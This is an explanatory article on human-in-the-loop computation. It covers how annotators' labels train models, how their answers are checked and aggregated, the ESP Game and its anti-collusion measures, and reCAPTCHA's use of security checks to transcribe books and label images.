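# Human-in-the-loop computation: how AI systems obtain labels, selections and judgements from people

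## What people contribute to a learning system, and how their answers are checked

In human-in-the-loop computation, software runs a process and people supply answers to it at certain steps. A program may show a stranger a photograph and store the word they type, or show a doctor two draft replies to a patient and record which one the doctor considers safer. Some people do this work for pay and some for fun. Others do it without noticing, because the task is part of something else they want to do, such as searching the web or logging in to an account.

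Human-in-the-loop computation arose because people could easily do some tasks that computers could not do well. Law and von Ahn's 2011 textbook, *Human Computation*, notes that people recognise objects and translate sentences with little effort, while the algorithms of the time did both badly. The methods that made progress learned from examples, which people had to provide. Machines now do both tasks well, largely because of this approach.

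### How a model learns from labelled examples

A program that has to tell whether a photograph contains a dog receives the photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Nobody has written a dependable rule that turns those numbers into "dog", so engineers let the program find one. They start with a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training set, which here is a collection of labelled photographs. A label is an answer attached to a piece of data, and the person who supplies it is an annotator.

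Training repeats one small step. The model takes in a photograph and gives a probability, say 0.30, that it shows a dog, and the software compares this with the label, which in this case is "dog". The software computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer, which here is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the penalty. Next time the same photograph might get 0.35, a penalty of 1.05. After millions of such steps the model should also answer correctly for photographs outside the training set, and engineers test this on labelled photographs that they held back.

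Supervised learning needs a lot of labels. Mühlhoff (2019), in *Human-aided artificial intelligence*, repeats figures from a 2017 talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng: more than 200 million facial images for the leading face-recognition systems, and more than 100,000 hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition.

The penalty depends on how far the model's answer is from the right one. The photograph does not come with a right answer, so someone who can already recognize the dog has to supply it as a label. That label is then the only standard for judging the model's answer. If annotators regularly label wolves as dogs, a model that does the same receives a lower penalty than one that identifies wolves correctly. The held-back photographs are mislabelled in the same way, so the test score will not reveal the error.

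Some training doesn't require annotators. The rules of chess determine who won a game, so a program can learn from its own wins and losses. A language model can begin its training by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote for other reasons. Developers use annotators when neither a rule nor the available data determines the answer.

### Labelling, curation and choice

People label data for learning systems by attaching answers to it, and they also curate it by deciding which data to keep, discard or rank higher. A reviewer who removes spam from a collection of web pages, for example, determines which pages the model learns from without giving it any labels. People also select from a system's output, such as the better of two summaries or one film from a row of ten, and the system can use these choices as feedback. These tasks can overlap. A moderator who marks a post as abusive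 has labelled it, and has also curated the data if the platform then deletes the post.

Mistakes in labelling, curating and choosing cause different problems. Anyone can find a wrong label by looking at the item again. Bad curation is harder to spot because the discarded items are gone. A choice shows only that the person preferred one option to another, and both may have been poor.

People can do any of this on request or in passing. Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives when asked, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement that software infers from something the person did for another purpose. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, give YouTube as an example. It records which videos someone watched, how long they watched them, and which displayed suggestions they didn't click. Implicit feedback is easy to collect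 in large amounts because nobody has to be asked for it, but someone has to guess what the act meant. For example, a viewer may let a video run to the end because they like it or because they have fallen asleep.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Software collects answers from people because it does not already have them, so it cannot check their responses against known correct answers. According to Law and von Ahn, one of the basic questions of the field is how to combine noisy answers from several people when there is no known truth to compare them with.

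One check is redundancy, which means giving the same item to several people and comparing their answers. Another is the control item, which has a known answer and which the software mixes in with the rest. Ten control items with two possible answers each separate guessers from honest annotators fairly well. Someone who guesses gets eight or more right about 5% of the time, while an honest annotator with 80% accuracy does so about 68% of the time. But a pass mark of eight would reject almost a third of such honest annotators. Control items also test only what their author was sure of, so they catch carelessness better than confusion over hard cases.

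Incentives help when they make the true answer the easiest one to give. In the ESP Game, an online guessing game from 2003, two strangers who cannot communicate score only when both type the same word for a picture, so the obvious strategy is to describe the picture. Incentives can also encourage people to value speed over accuracy. Tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid task market, usually pay a few cents each, which favours whoever answers fastest.

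The form of the question also affects the answers. Annotators asked "What is in this picture?" answer "dog", "puppy" and "Labrador", which are all correct but do not match. Software can count the answers to "Is there a dog in this picture?", but that question suggests a dog to the annotator. Reeves, in *Human-Computer Interaction issues in Human Computation*, objects to treating people as processing nodes, because people interpret a task and fit their answers to what they think it is for. His example is Eyespy, a mobile game in which players photographed landmarks for other players to find. Players picked landmarks that a stranger could recognise and framed the pictures accordingly. This was exactly what the designers wanted for a collection of navigation photographs, but it would have biased a sample meant to represent the streets fairly.

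Most of these checks are older than electronic computers. The word "computer" once meant a person who calculated for a living. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, a US agency that created jobs during the Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. The project had about 450 staff at its peak, according to *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards institute NIST, and most of them knew little mathematics. A planning committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke each formula into steps of plain arithmetic, and most workers only did addition. Since many did not understand negative numbers, they wrote positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall had instructions to pass any sheet that mixed the colours to Group 2.

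NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* reports that one group of the project's workers calculated and another looked for errors. Rankin writes in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that the worksheets also let workers check one another before a supervisor saw the page. TIME reported that workers on a separate project in Philadelphia, for navigation tables, would compute each value twice, independently, and then check it, with nine million computations in all.

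Arithmetic also allows checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes several that the project's staff used. In differencing tests, they subtracted each entry from the next, then did the same with the differences. For a smooth function, the results settle into a regular pattern, so a wrong digit stands out. The staff also added entries in groups of ten. Two volumes held the logarithms of whole numbers and two more held the logarithms of those numbers divided by 10,000, so matching entries had to differ by 4 ln 10 and matching sums of ten entries by 40 ln 10. Finally, they compared long stretches with another author's table and found no error in either. If two clerks made the same slip, it would have passed a double computation but still shown up in the differences. Differencing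 relies on a regular pattern in the correct answers, which questions such as "is this a dog?" lack.

### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

With labels, then, one person's answer has little to stand against except other people's answers. Aggregation means combining several answers into one, and the simplest way is to count. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of one another. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.896, or 89.6%. The same sum for five annotators gives

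0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942.

With seven annotators, voting reaches 96.7% accuracy. Each extra pair costs the same but improves accuracy by less than the previous pair did. Voting also improves accuracy only when annotators are right more than half the time. If three annotators are each 40% accurate, their majority vote is only 35.2% accurate.

This calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone mislabels one photograph in ten, such as a wolf that anyone would take for a dog. On the rest, each annotator is right eight times in nine, and their mistakes are independent. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote is now right only 86.9% of the time with three annotators and 89.0% with five. No number of annotators can get past 90%, because they all give the same wrong answer on the remaining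 tenth of the photographs.

Agreement is a misleading sign of quality when annotators share errors, because shared errors make the data worse while raising the rate of agreement. With independent errors, the three annotators agree unanimously on 52% of the photographs, and about 1.5% of those unanimous answers are wrong. With the wolves mixed in, they agree unanimously on 73%, and about 14% of those answers are wrong.

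Statistical models improve on simply counting answers, but only for some kinds of error. A typical model starts with the majority answers, scores each annotator against them, gives more weight to those who score well, recomputes the answers, and repeats until the results barely change. This works well when one annotator in a careful group is careless. It doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share, because those who make them agree with the majority and are scored as reliable.

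### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage is flattering when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two annotators look at 100 photographs, few of which contain a dog:

| | B: dog | B: no dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no dog | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

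They agree on 90 photographs out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them says "dog" 10% of the time, and two people who answered at random at that rate would both say "dog" on 1% of the photographs and both say "no dog" on 81%. Chance alone yields 82%. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

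A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the same pair had agreed on 45 dogs and 45 photographs without dogs, and disagreed on the other ten, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance would account for only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The lower kappa for the actual labels fits the table, where the two disagreed twice as often as they agreed on photographs in which at least one of them saw a dog. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so two annotators who both mistake every wolf for a dog can still score 1.

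Agreement between annotators and correctness need to be measured separately. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) measured both in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, while preparing the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English in which every word is tagged with its part of speech. To find out whether annotators should tag raw text by hand or correct a program's tags, they had four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each do both, on eight samples of 2,000 words.

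Correcting the program's draft was faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging from scratch. It took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, against 44 for tagging. Annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging. Measured against a carefully checked reference version, their error rates were 4.0% when correcting and 5.4% when tagging. The program's uncorrected draft differed from the reference on 9.6% of words, so the annotators' corrections made it more accurate.

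The gain in speed is large and easy to believe, but the other two results need more care. Annotators who correct the same draft can all leave the same wrong tag in place, and then they agree but are wrong. This is the wolf problem with a machine as the source. Comparing their tags with the reference should reveal these errors, but the reference was derived from the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and the drafting program had learned from the same corpus, so some of the program's tagging patterns may have counted as correct for that reason. The annotators had also trained for 15 hours on correcting and only 6 on tagging, and all of them did their tagging first, which gave them more practice by the time they corrected. These problems do not overturn the result, but the true gap in accuracy may be smaller than 1.4 points.

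One text full of chemical and other formulas raised disagreement among the correctors from 3.5% to 4.1%. A symbol had replaced each formula, and annotators tagged it differently because the guidelines did not say which part of speech it was. Elsewhere in the project, Marcus and colleagues addressed similar problems by letting annotators give an ambiguous word two tags and by dropping one grammatical distinction that annotators could not make consistently when forced to.

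### How interfaces obtain the work, and where the ability lies

All these checks assume that the people have turned up. Getting them to do so is a design problem of its own, and Mühlhoff, a philosopher, puts it at the centre of his account of modern AI. He distinguishes five ways in which an interface captures human cognition, each with its own hold over the user:

- Games such as the ESP Game, where the hold is fun.
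- "Trapping and tracking". A task blocks the way to something the user wants, as in the security check reCAPTCHA, or software records what the user does along the way, as Google Search does with clicks. People put up with it because they need the service.
- Social habit. Facebook users who tag a friend in a photograph supply a labelled face. In 2017 Facebook began telling people when it had recognised them, and let them say if it was wrong. The company presented this as a privacy feature; for Mühlhoff it was also a steady supply of corrections.
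- Discounts, as when an insurer charges less to customers who wear an activity tracker or install a driving sensor.
- Low pay on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Mühlhoff puts paid content moderation here too, and cites an estimate of more than 100,000 moderators worldwide.

Mühlhoff grants that a driver who carries a sensor for an insurance discount contributes only indirectly, but replies that each record gives the insurer one more comparison for sorting everybody else. Law and von Ahn do not count merely carrying a sensor as human computation if the person has no conscious part in determining the result. Their view seems better here, because a driver who brakes hard supplies a measurement without answering a question. A searcher who skips two results and opens the third does make a judgement, even if nobody asked for it.

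Mühlhoff also argues that intelligence belongs to the whole network of people and machines, because today's systems embed human skills where older ones imitated them. He thinks the usual view, which he calls simulative, no longer fits, since it locates intelligence inside the machine and tests for it from outside, as Alan Turing's imitation test does. He cites two remarks from Ng's 2017 talk, that AI could soon automate whatever takes a person about a second of thought and that progress tends to level off near human performance. Both suggested to him that machine ability stays tied to the human ability it draws on. Later systems can do tasks that take people far more than a second of thought, so this part of the argument no longer holds up well. His argument about search engines is still more convincing, because new pages appear all the time and the meaning of a query shifts. A search engine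 therefore never finishes training, and its users' clicks remain part of how it works.

Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from definitions. He and his colleagues define a social machine as one in which human beings carry out some of the subtasks, through an interface that standardises what they can do and say. They count any system as intelligent if it chooses its own actions and does better than chance at reaching a goal. By that test, a video recommender and its viewers together form an intelligent system, as an ant colony does, and the intelligence lies in the interaction of all the parts. The viewers want something to watch, and they need not share the system's goal of advertising revenue or know that it has a goal. Cristianini and his colleagues count Mechanical Turk as a social machine but not as an agent in its own right, because an outside customer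 sets its tasks. In *Social Machines*, a chapter of his book *The Shortcut* (2023), Cristianini adds that what we find depends on where we draw the boundaries of the system.

The opposing view is that a trained model has the ability itself, wherever it got it. When people teach a child to read, nobody concludes that the child's reading belongs to a network of child and teachers. Once trained, a dog classifier runs on a laptop with no connection to anyone. *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023) includes an example that is even harder to reconcile with the network view, although Cristianini does not present it that way. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, could beat all of its creators. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing itself, and its creators could not have supplied the skill it ended up with.

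This disagreement is partly about the definition of intelligence. If intelligence means doing better than chance at a goal, then colonies, markets and recommenders have it by definition, but this won't persuade a critic who means something narrower. The disagreement is also partly testable, by removing the people and seeing what the system can still do. The dog classifier works as well as before, but its annotators' mistakes stay in it permanently. A recommender keeps its parameters but can no longer learn what a new viewer likes, or whether anyone wants to watch a video posted that morning.

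## The ESP Game: labels from players who agree

In 2003 search engines found pictures by their file names, captions and nearby text. Google's first picture for "car" was a map of Chicago, probably because the file was named car.gif. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University wanted people to label the web's pictures instead. Labelling is tedious and paying for it would have been expensive, so they turned it into an online game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes how the game worked and what its first four months produced.

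### A round of the game

The server starts new games every 30 seconds and pairs waiting players at random. Both players in a pair see the same picture and type guesses, but they cannot see each other's guesses or send messages. Once both have typed the same word, even at different times, they score points and move on to the next picture. In the designers' example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", so they match on "purse". A pair has two and a half minutes for up to 15 pictures and earns a large bonus for finishing the set. Either player can ask to pass on a hard picture, but the game skips it only if both do.

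Players are told to "think like each other", not to describe the picture, which is where the name ESP (extrasensory perception) comes from. But the picture is the only thing the two strangers have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match. If one player has typed five words and the other picks a word at random from the game's 73,000-word dictionary, the chance of a match is only about 1 in 14,600.

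For the same reason, a match can be used in place of a known answer. The software cannot tell what the picture shows, but two people who cannot confer are unlikely to both type "purse" unless they see one. This is redundancy with an immediate reward, since players learn at once whether their answers agree and lose time when they don't. As with any redundancy, it does not catch a mistake that both players share.

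### Taboo words and the life of a picture

Without some restriction, pair after pair would agree on "dog" for the same photograph. The software therefore makes each accepted label a taboo word for that picture. Later pairs see up to six taboo words beside the picture and may not type them, their singulars or plurals, or phrases containing them. The designers could also set how many pairs must agree on a word before the software accepts it, and they ran the game with this threshold at one.

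Von Ahn and Dabbish print one picture with its labels. If their list follows the order in which pairs agreed, the picture went through the game like this:

| Pair | Taboo words on the screen | Word the pair agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | dog |
| 2 | dog | leash |
| 3 | dog, leash | German |
| 4 | dog, leash, German | Shepard |
| 5 | dog, leash, German, Shepard | standing |
| 6 | dog, leash, German, Shepard, standing | canine |

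The taboo words pushed players towards detail, and the breed had appeared by the fourth pair. Its name was split across two labels, probably because a guess could have at most 13 characters and "German shepherd" has 15. Two strangers made the same spelling mistake, which produced the label "shepard". The game showed misspelled words in yellow as a warning but evidently still accepted them. With a threshold of three, three pairs would have had to make the same mistake. The sixth label, "canine", adds almost nothing to "dog".

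A seventh pair would have to find something else, such as "fur" or "collar". When pairs can no longer agree on anything new and keep passing, the software retires the picture. It brings the picture back several months later, because language changes and a person players once labelled "cool" may no longer seem so. Pairs may also keep passing because the picture was too confusing from the start, and the software retires it then too.

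### Recorded partners and collusion

When only one person is online, the software pairs them with a recording of a player from an earlier game and replays each guess at its original time. A match on the word that the original pair agreed on adds support for that label, while a match on a different word produces a new label.

Recordings also protect against cheating. If a group of players agreed on a website to type "a" for every picture, any two of them in the same game would score every time and add useless labels to the data. Random pairing makes this rare while the group is small. If one player in 100 follows the plan, about one game in 10,000 pairs two of them. The 30-second wait makes it harder for friends to join the same game by logging in together, and the software refuses to pair two players with the same internet address. If the plan spreads anyway, the average time to a match should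 drop sharply. The operators can then pair people with recordings made before the plan existed, so that typing "a" doesn't produce a match.

Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested making each agreed word taboo for the rest of a pair's session, so that "a" would work only once. Players could still cheat by typing "one" for the first picture and "two" for the second. But with a threshold above one, "one" becomes a label only if the same picture comes first in several games between cheaters.

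### Four months of play and three tests

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Over 80% of them came back on another day, and 33 played more than 1,000 games each, or over 40 hours of play. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute on average.

Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the labels in three ways. In the first, they chose ten labels at random from those attached to more than eight pictures, among them "car", "smiling" and "Witherspoon", and looked at the pictures each one retrieved. Every picture fitted its label. This is good evidence that the labels were rarely wrong, but it doesn't show how many pictures of cars lacked the label "car".

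For the second test, 15 people who had not played the game each typed the six words that best described each of 20 pictures. For every picture, at least five of the game's six labels were among their words. That is a lenient standard, since 15 people can supply up to 90 different words per picture. In the reverse comparison, which is more demanding, the three words that people typed most often for each picture were all among the game's labels.

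Another 15 people then saw 20 pictures with the first six labels for each. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it. The pictures in both tests came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels. Pairs had kept finding words for these pictures, so labels for harder pictures may have been worse.

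### The forecast for the whole web

The most quoted figure from the 2004 article is its forecast that 5,000 people playing around the clock could give each of the 425 million images then in Google's index one label in 31 days. They would form 2,500 pairs, each producing 3.89 labels a minute, for a total of about 14 million labels a day. The designers thought this realistic because the big gaming sites each had more than 100,000 people playing at once.

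The arithmetic is right, but the ESP Game had far fewer than 5,000 players at a time. At the measured rate, the labels from the first four months correspond to an average of about two pairs playing at any moment. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played and the game had collected over 50 million labels, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013). The 5,000 players in the forecast would have produced that many labels in four days.

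Google had the audience that the game lacked. Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* reported in 2006 that von Ahn had said in a talk at Google that 5,000 simultaneous players could label the company's whole image index in two months. Google launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, that August. Von Ahn told Search Engine Watch that the company had licensed his game (*Google Images Labeler*).

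The results page in Google's version weakened its safeguards by showing players their partner's guesses after a game, which let strangers pass words on. One player, commenting on Cutts's *Google Image Labeler Game* (2006), a blog post by a Google engineer, enjoyed seeing these guesses. Within a month, players were reportedly typing "carcinoma", "congenita" and other words that had nothing to do with the pictures. Others saw these words among their partners' guesses and began to use them too, for fun and for points, so the words spread without players arranging anything in advance. Google filtered them out in early 2007.

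The company closed the game in September 2011, in a clear-out of ten products that it announced in *A fall spring-clean* (2011).

### A program that played without seeing the picture

Honest players caused a more serious problem. Players score only by matching, so entering a word that few others would think of wastes time, even when it is the best description. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) gives the example of a player who recognises an oak but is much more likely to match by entering "tree", "leaves" or "green" than "oak".

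"Rethinking the ESP Game" examined labels for about 14,500 pictures from Google's version and found that many were obvious or redundant. Of the pictures labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and colours made up over 10% of the taboo words. These labels are correct but of little use to a search engine. Microsoft's image search already returned 150 million results for "car", so another picture with that label would add little, whereas a specific label such as "talbot 1923" might help someone searching for that car.

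To find out how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played against people without using the picture at all. It had only the taboo words and statistics from earlier label lists. For each possible next word t and the set T of taboo words on the screen, it computed

P(t is next | T) ∝ P(t) × ∏ P(s is already present | t is next), where the product is over every s in T.

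The first factor is how common the word is overall. The others measure how often each taboo word came before that word on earlier lists. The formula also blends in each taboo word's overall frequency, so that a pair of words never seen together does not reduce the product to zero. The program then typed the most likely words at about human speed. Given the taboo words "car" and "suv", it entered "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched its partner on "truck" for 120 points.

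Over 205 games and 1,335 pictures, the program matched its human partner on 69% of pictures, and on 81% of the 1,105 pictures that had at least one taboo word. This implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the pictures without taboo words. Its success therefore came from the taboo words, which indicated the kind of picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish had introduced them to force players to add new labels, but a player who reads "sky" can type "clouds" without looking at the picture.

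Robertson and colleagues also measured how much information each label added, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the label before it appeared. A less predictable word has a higher value, and one bit less means the word was twice as likely. The first label on a picture carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5, so the fifth was about three times as predictable. Within a single turn, however, people's guesses became less predictable, rising from 8.7 bits for the first guess to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones. Players thought of unusual words if the turn lasted long enough, but the game kept only the word that matched, which in games against the program was typically the partner's second guess.

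The program could produce a short list of likely words, but it needed someone who could see the picture to pick out the right one. It entered about four words per picture, and only 17% of all the words it entered matched. Still, the experiment shows that a match doesn't require two people who have both looked at the picture, and that much of what players typed could have come from a table of word frequencies.

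Google later divided the work in roughly this way when it brought Image Labeler back in 2016 as a set of yes-or-no questions. In Google's words, people "help us verify our classification of images" by accepting or rejecting labels that its software proposes. The answers are easy to count, but people can't add a label the software didn't propose, such as "talbot 1923".

### Changing what the game pays for

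The game's designers had made some allowance for difficulty. According to *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006), a match was worth more points if the picture had more taboo words. This rewarded pairs for working on well-labelled pictures, but "canine" and "collar" still scored the same on any given picture. Google went further and awarded 50 to 150 points depending on how specific the word was. The difference was too small to matter. When Robertson and colleagues had their program aim for the highest score instead of the most matches, its first word changed in only 5% of cases.

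They proposed three other schemes:

- The game could pay in proportion to −log₂ p. "Red" would then earn little beside "sunset" and "sky", where anyone could predict it, and more beside "face" and "nose". Players could even treat this as a contest to outwit the machine.
- Predictable words could stay locked for a while. "Frigate bird" would match at once, but "black" only after ten seconds.
- The game could hide the taboo words, show only how many there were, and pay nothing for a match on one of them. Players would have to begin with less obvious words, and a program like theirs would lose its clues.

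They had not tried any of these on players. The third looks most promising as a defence against guessing from the list, but it would also make the game more frustrating, which could drive players away and reduce the number of labels collected.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, Shaili Jain and David Parkes (2008) ask whether better scoring could change what sensible players do. They model a picture as a set of words, some common and some rare. Each player thinks of a fixed number of these words, drawing only on the common ones with low effort and on the whole set with high effort, and then decides in what order to type them. If one player types "dog, leash, collar" and the other types "animal, dog, leash", they match on "dog" at position 2, the later of its positions in the two lists.

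Suppose first that players only want to match early, which is roughly what equal points and a clock encourage. If my partner types common words first, my best chance of an early match is to do the same, starting with my most common word and working down the list. Low effort also helps, because it fills my list with words my partner is likely to have. Jain and Parkes prove that low effort with common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Low effort is the best reply even to a partner who makes a high effort. The model puts no penalty on thinking harder, so the dull labels can be explained without assuming that players are lazy.

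In the later version of the model, Jain and Parkes assume instead that players care about matching on rare words, not about speed. Typing the rarest words first is then an equilibrium. High effort is also part of an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off roughly as they do in English and each step towards a rarer word adds the same number of points. So a fairly simple scoring rule might be enough. But the result assumes that players stop caring about speed, which a real pair with 15 pictures and a running clock could hardly do. The 2008 model also leaves out taboo words. In practice, the operator doesn't know in advance which words suit a picture. They suggest correcting the points later, as more pairs play, so players would have to wait for part of their score.

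They also describe a version by other researchers in which a third player, the "blocker", types words that the other two are not allowed to match on. This gives the blocker a reason to think of the obvious words and rule them out.

### Games that do not depend on matching words

By 2008 von Ahn and Dabbish had sorted such games by what counts as winning. The ESP Game is an output-agreement game, in which two players get the same input and must produce the same output. Von Ahn and Dabbish described two alternatives as general templates for other tasks, and both also remove the pressure to type whatever a stranger would type.

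In an inversion-problem game, one player describes an input and the other must guess it. In Verbosity, which collects common-sense facts, the describer gets a secret word such as "milk" and might offer the clues "it is white" and "people usually eat cereal with it". The first clue fits thousands of things, so a describer who stops there will probably lose, while in the ESP Game a word as general as "white" is often a good move. A correct guess shows that the clues were sufficient together, but not that each was true, because a good guesser can get to "milk" in spite of one bad clue.

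Input-agreement games give players even more freedom in choosing their words. In TagATune, two players each hear a piece of music, which may or may not be the same one. They describe what they hear, read each other's descriptions, and decide whether the pieces are the same, which the game can check. Their words don't have to match, so one can write "slow cello" and the other "sad, strings" and both can still answer correctly. A vague description such as "music" would not help them decide.

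The players now have only two answers to choose from, so someone who ignores the music is right half the time. Input-agreement games can discourage guessing by giving no points for a wrong answer and more points for each consecutive right answer. A player who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row.

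## reCAPTCHA: transcription as part of a security check

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, which can open thousands of email accounts or buy up the tickets to a concert. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the classic form, software draws a few characters, distorts them, and lets in anyone who types them correctly. The test works only while people can read the characters and programs can't. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), the search engine AltaVista used distorted text in this way in 1997. Von Ahn and three colleagues coined the name in 2000.

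By 2007 people were solving an estimated 60 million CAPTCHAs a day, at about ten seconds each. Von Ahn told Carnegie Mellon University that this wasted more than 150,000 hours of human work daily. The answers had no further use because the software had generated the characters itself. His team's service, reCAPTCHA, replaced those characters with words from old books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read. This made the answers useful, but a website could not check them because nobody had yet identified the words.

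### Two words, one of them known

*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *Science*, 2008) describes a security check that shows people two words but checks their answer to only one. Two text-recognition programs first read a scanned page. If they read a word differently, or if it isn't in an English dictionary, the software marks it as suspicious. It then pairs the suspicious word with a control word, whose correct reading it already knows, distorts both further, and shows them in random order.

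The control word serves as both the security check and a control item. A visitor who types it correctly gets in, and the software records their answer for the other word as a vote. Visitors can't easily tell which word is the control, so it is safest for them to read both carefully.

Each person's answer counts as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. The software accepts a spelling once it has at least 2.5 votes. In the published example, the control word is "overlooks" and the unknown word is "morning". Suppose that one program has read "morning" as "moming", because the r and n run together, and the other has read it as "mcrning". The voting might then go like this:

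| Who answers | Control word | Unknown word | Votes for "morning" | Votes for "moming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two programs | – | moming, mcrning | 0 | 0.5 |
| Visitor 1 | right | morning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visitor 2 | wrong | not counted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visitor 3 | right | moming | 1 | 1.5 |
| Visitor 4 | right | morning | 2 | 1.5 |
| Visitor 5 | right | morning | 3 | 1.5 |

The fifth visitor's answer settles the word, but if visitor 4 had made the same mistake as visitor 3, "moming" would have reached 2.5 votes and won. The half votes save work when a program is right, but they also help a wrong reading win when people make the same mistake as the program. reCAPTCHA distorts the word differently for each visitor to make shared mistakes less likely.

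About 68% of words needed only two human answers, and another 18% needed three. Two people's votes were too few on their own for a spelling to be accepted, so in the two-answer cases at least one program must already have produced the accepted spelling. For most suspicious words, then, people were confirming a reading that the software had already produced but could not verify. The software discarded a word as unreadable if six people asked for a different pair of words before any spelling was accepted.

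When the first three human answers matched each other but neither program's reading, the word became a control word for later visitors. Because these control answers came from visitors, an attacker might try to corrupt them. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that a program guessing at random would pass three different control words once in 10¹⁵ attempts. That calculation doesn't cover people, who can read the control words and could agree to type the same nonsense for the unknown ones. They would have to guess which word was the control and be shown the same unknown word. If one visitor in 100 took part, they would give all three first answers for about one unknown word in a million.

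### Accuracy and output

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles dating from 1860 to 1970. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. A standard text-recognition program got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professionals' transcription originally contained 189 errors, so people logging in to websites did almost as well as the professionals, even though they couldn't see the rest of the sentence.

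The 99.1% accuracy is for the whole text, most of which the software had read without help. In books, about a quarter of the words were suspicious. If the same was true of these articles and every error was in a suspicious word, the accuracy on those words would have been about 96%. The real figure was probably higher, because the most common errors arose when the software divided the page into words incorrectly or missed some words. But the researchers rechecked the professional version only where reCAPTCHA disagreed with it, so they would not have noticed a mistake common to both. The 99.1% figure also includes automatic corrections for predictable human mistakes.

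In its first year, reCAPTCHA used answers to 1.2 billion challenges to transcribe over 440 million words, the equivalent of 17,600 books, at about 2.7 challenges per word. By the end of that year, it was running on more than 40,000 websites and transcribing four million words a day, which would have taken more than 1,500 full-time typists. Visitors took 13.1 seconds on average to complete a challenge, compared with 13.5 seconds for an ordinary CAPTCHA. They passed 96.1% of the time, but the rate was as low as 92.6% in some countries where English is not the native language, because the test partly measured knowledge of English.

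### From books to street photographs

Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009 and used it for Google Books. From 2012 visitors also read house numbers in photographs from Street View, the street-level imagery in Google Maps. In December 2014 Google introduced version 2, in which visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot" while software assesses their behaviour. Visitors whose behaviour looks suspicious have to pick out pictures, such as every tile that shows a traffic light.

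Google said publicly that it used the answers. In a text that a developer copied as *Creation of Value*, it wrote that solving CAPTCHAs helped to digitise text, annotate images and build machine-learning datasets, and that answers about Street View made its maps more accurate. Its later page for version 3, quoted by a forum user in *recaptcha is there method in monotony*, still listed images and datasets but no longer mentioned text.

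Many people also believe that the picture tiles train the driverless cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* said readers were playing a very small part in piloting such a car. The evidence is mostly that the tiles show what a driver sees. Healy, a magazine writer, asked engineers outside the company about the idea. One at a carmaker thought it made sense, and another suspected that the answers were used to double-check Waymo's software. Waymo would not confirm it. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied the claim and said that the answers only improved Google Maps.

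### Why the test wears out

reCAPTCHA uses words that software can't read both to block automated programs and to get people to transcribe those words. Each correct answer helps complete the transcription, but if developers train text-recognition software on these answers, such words become less effective at blocking programs. The same problem arises with images of house numbers and traffic lights.

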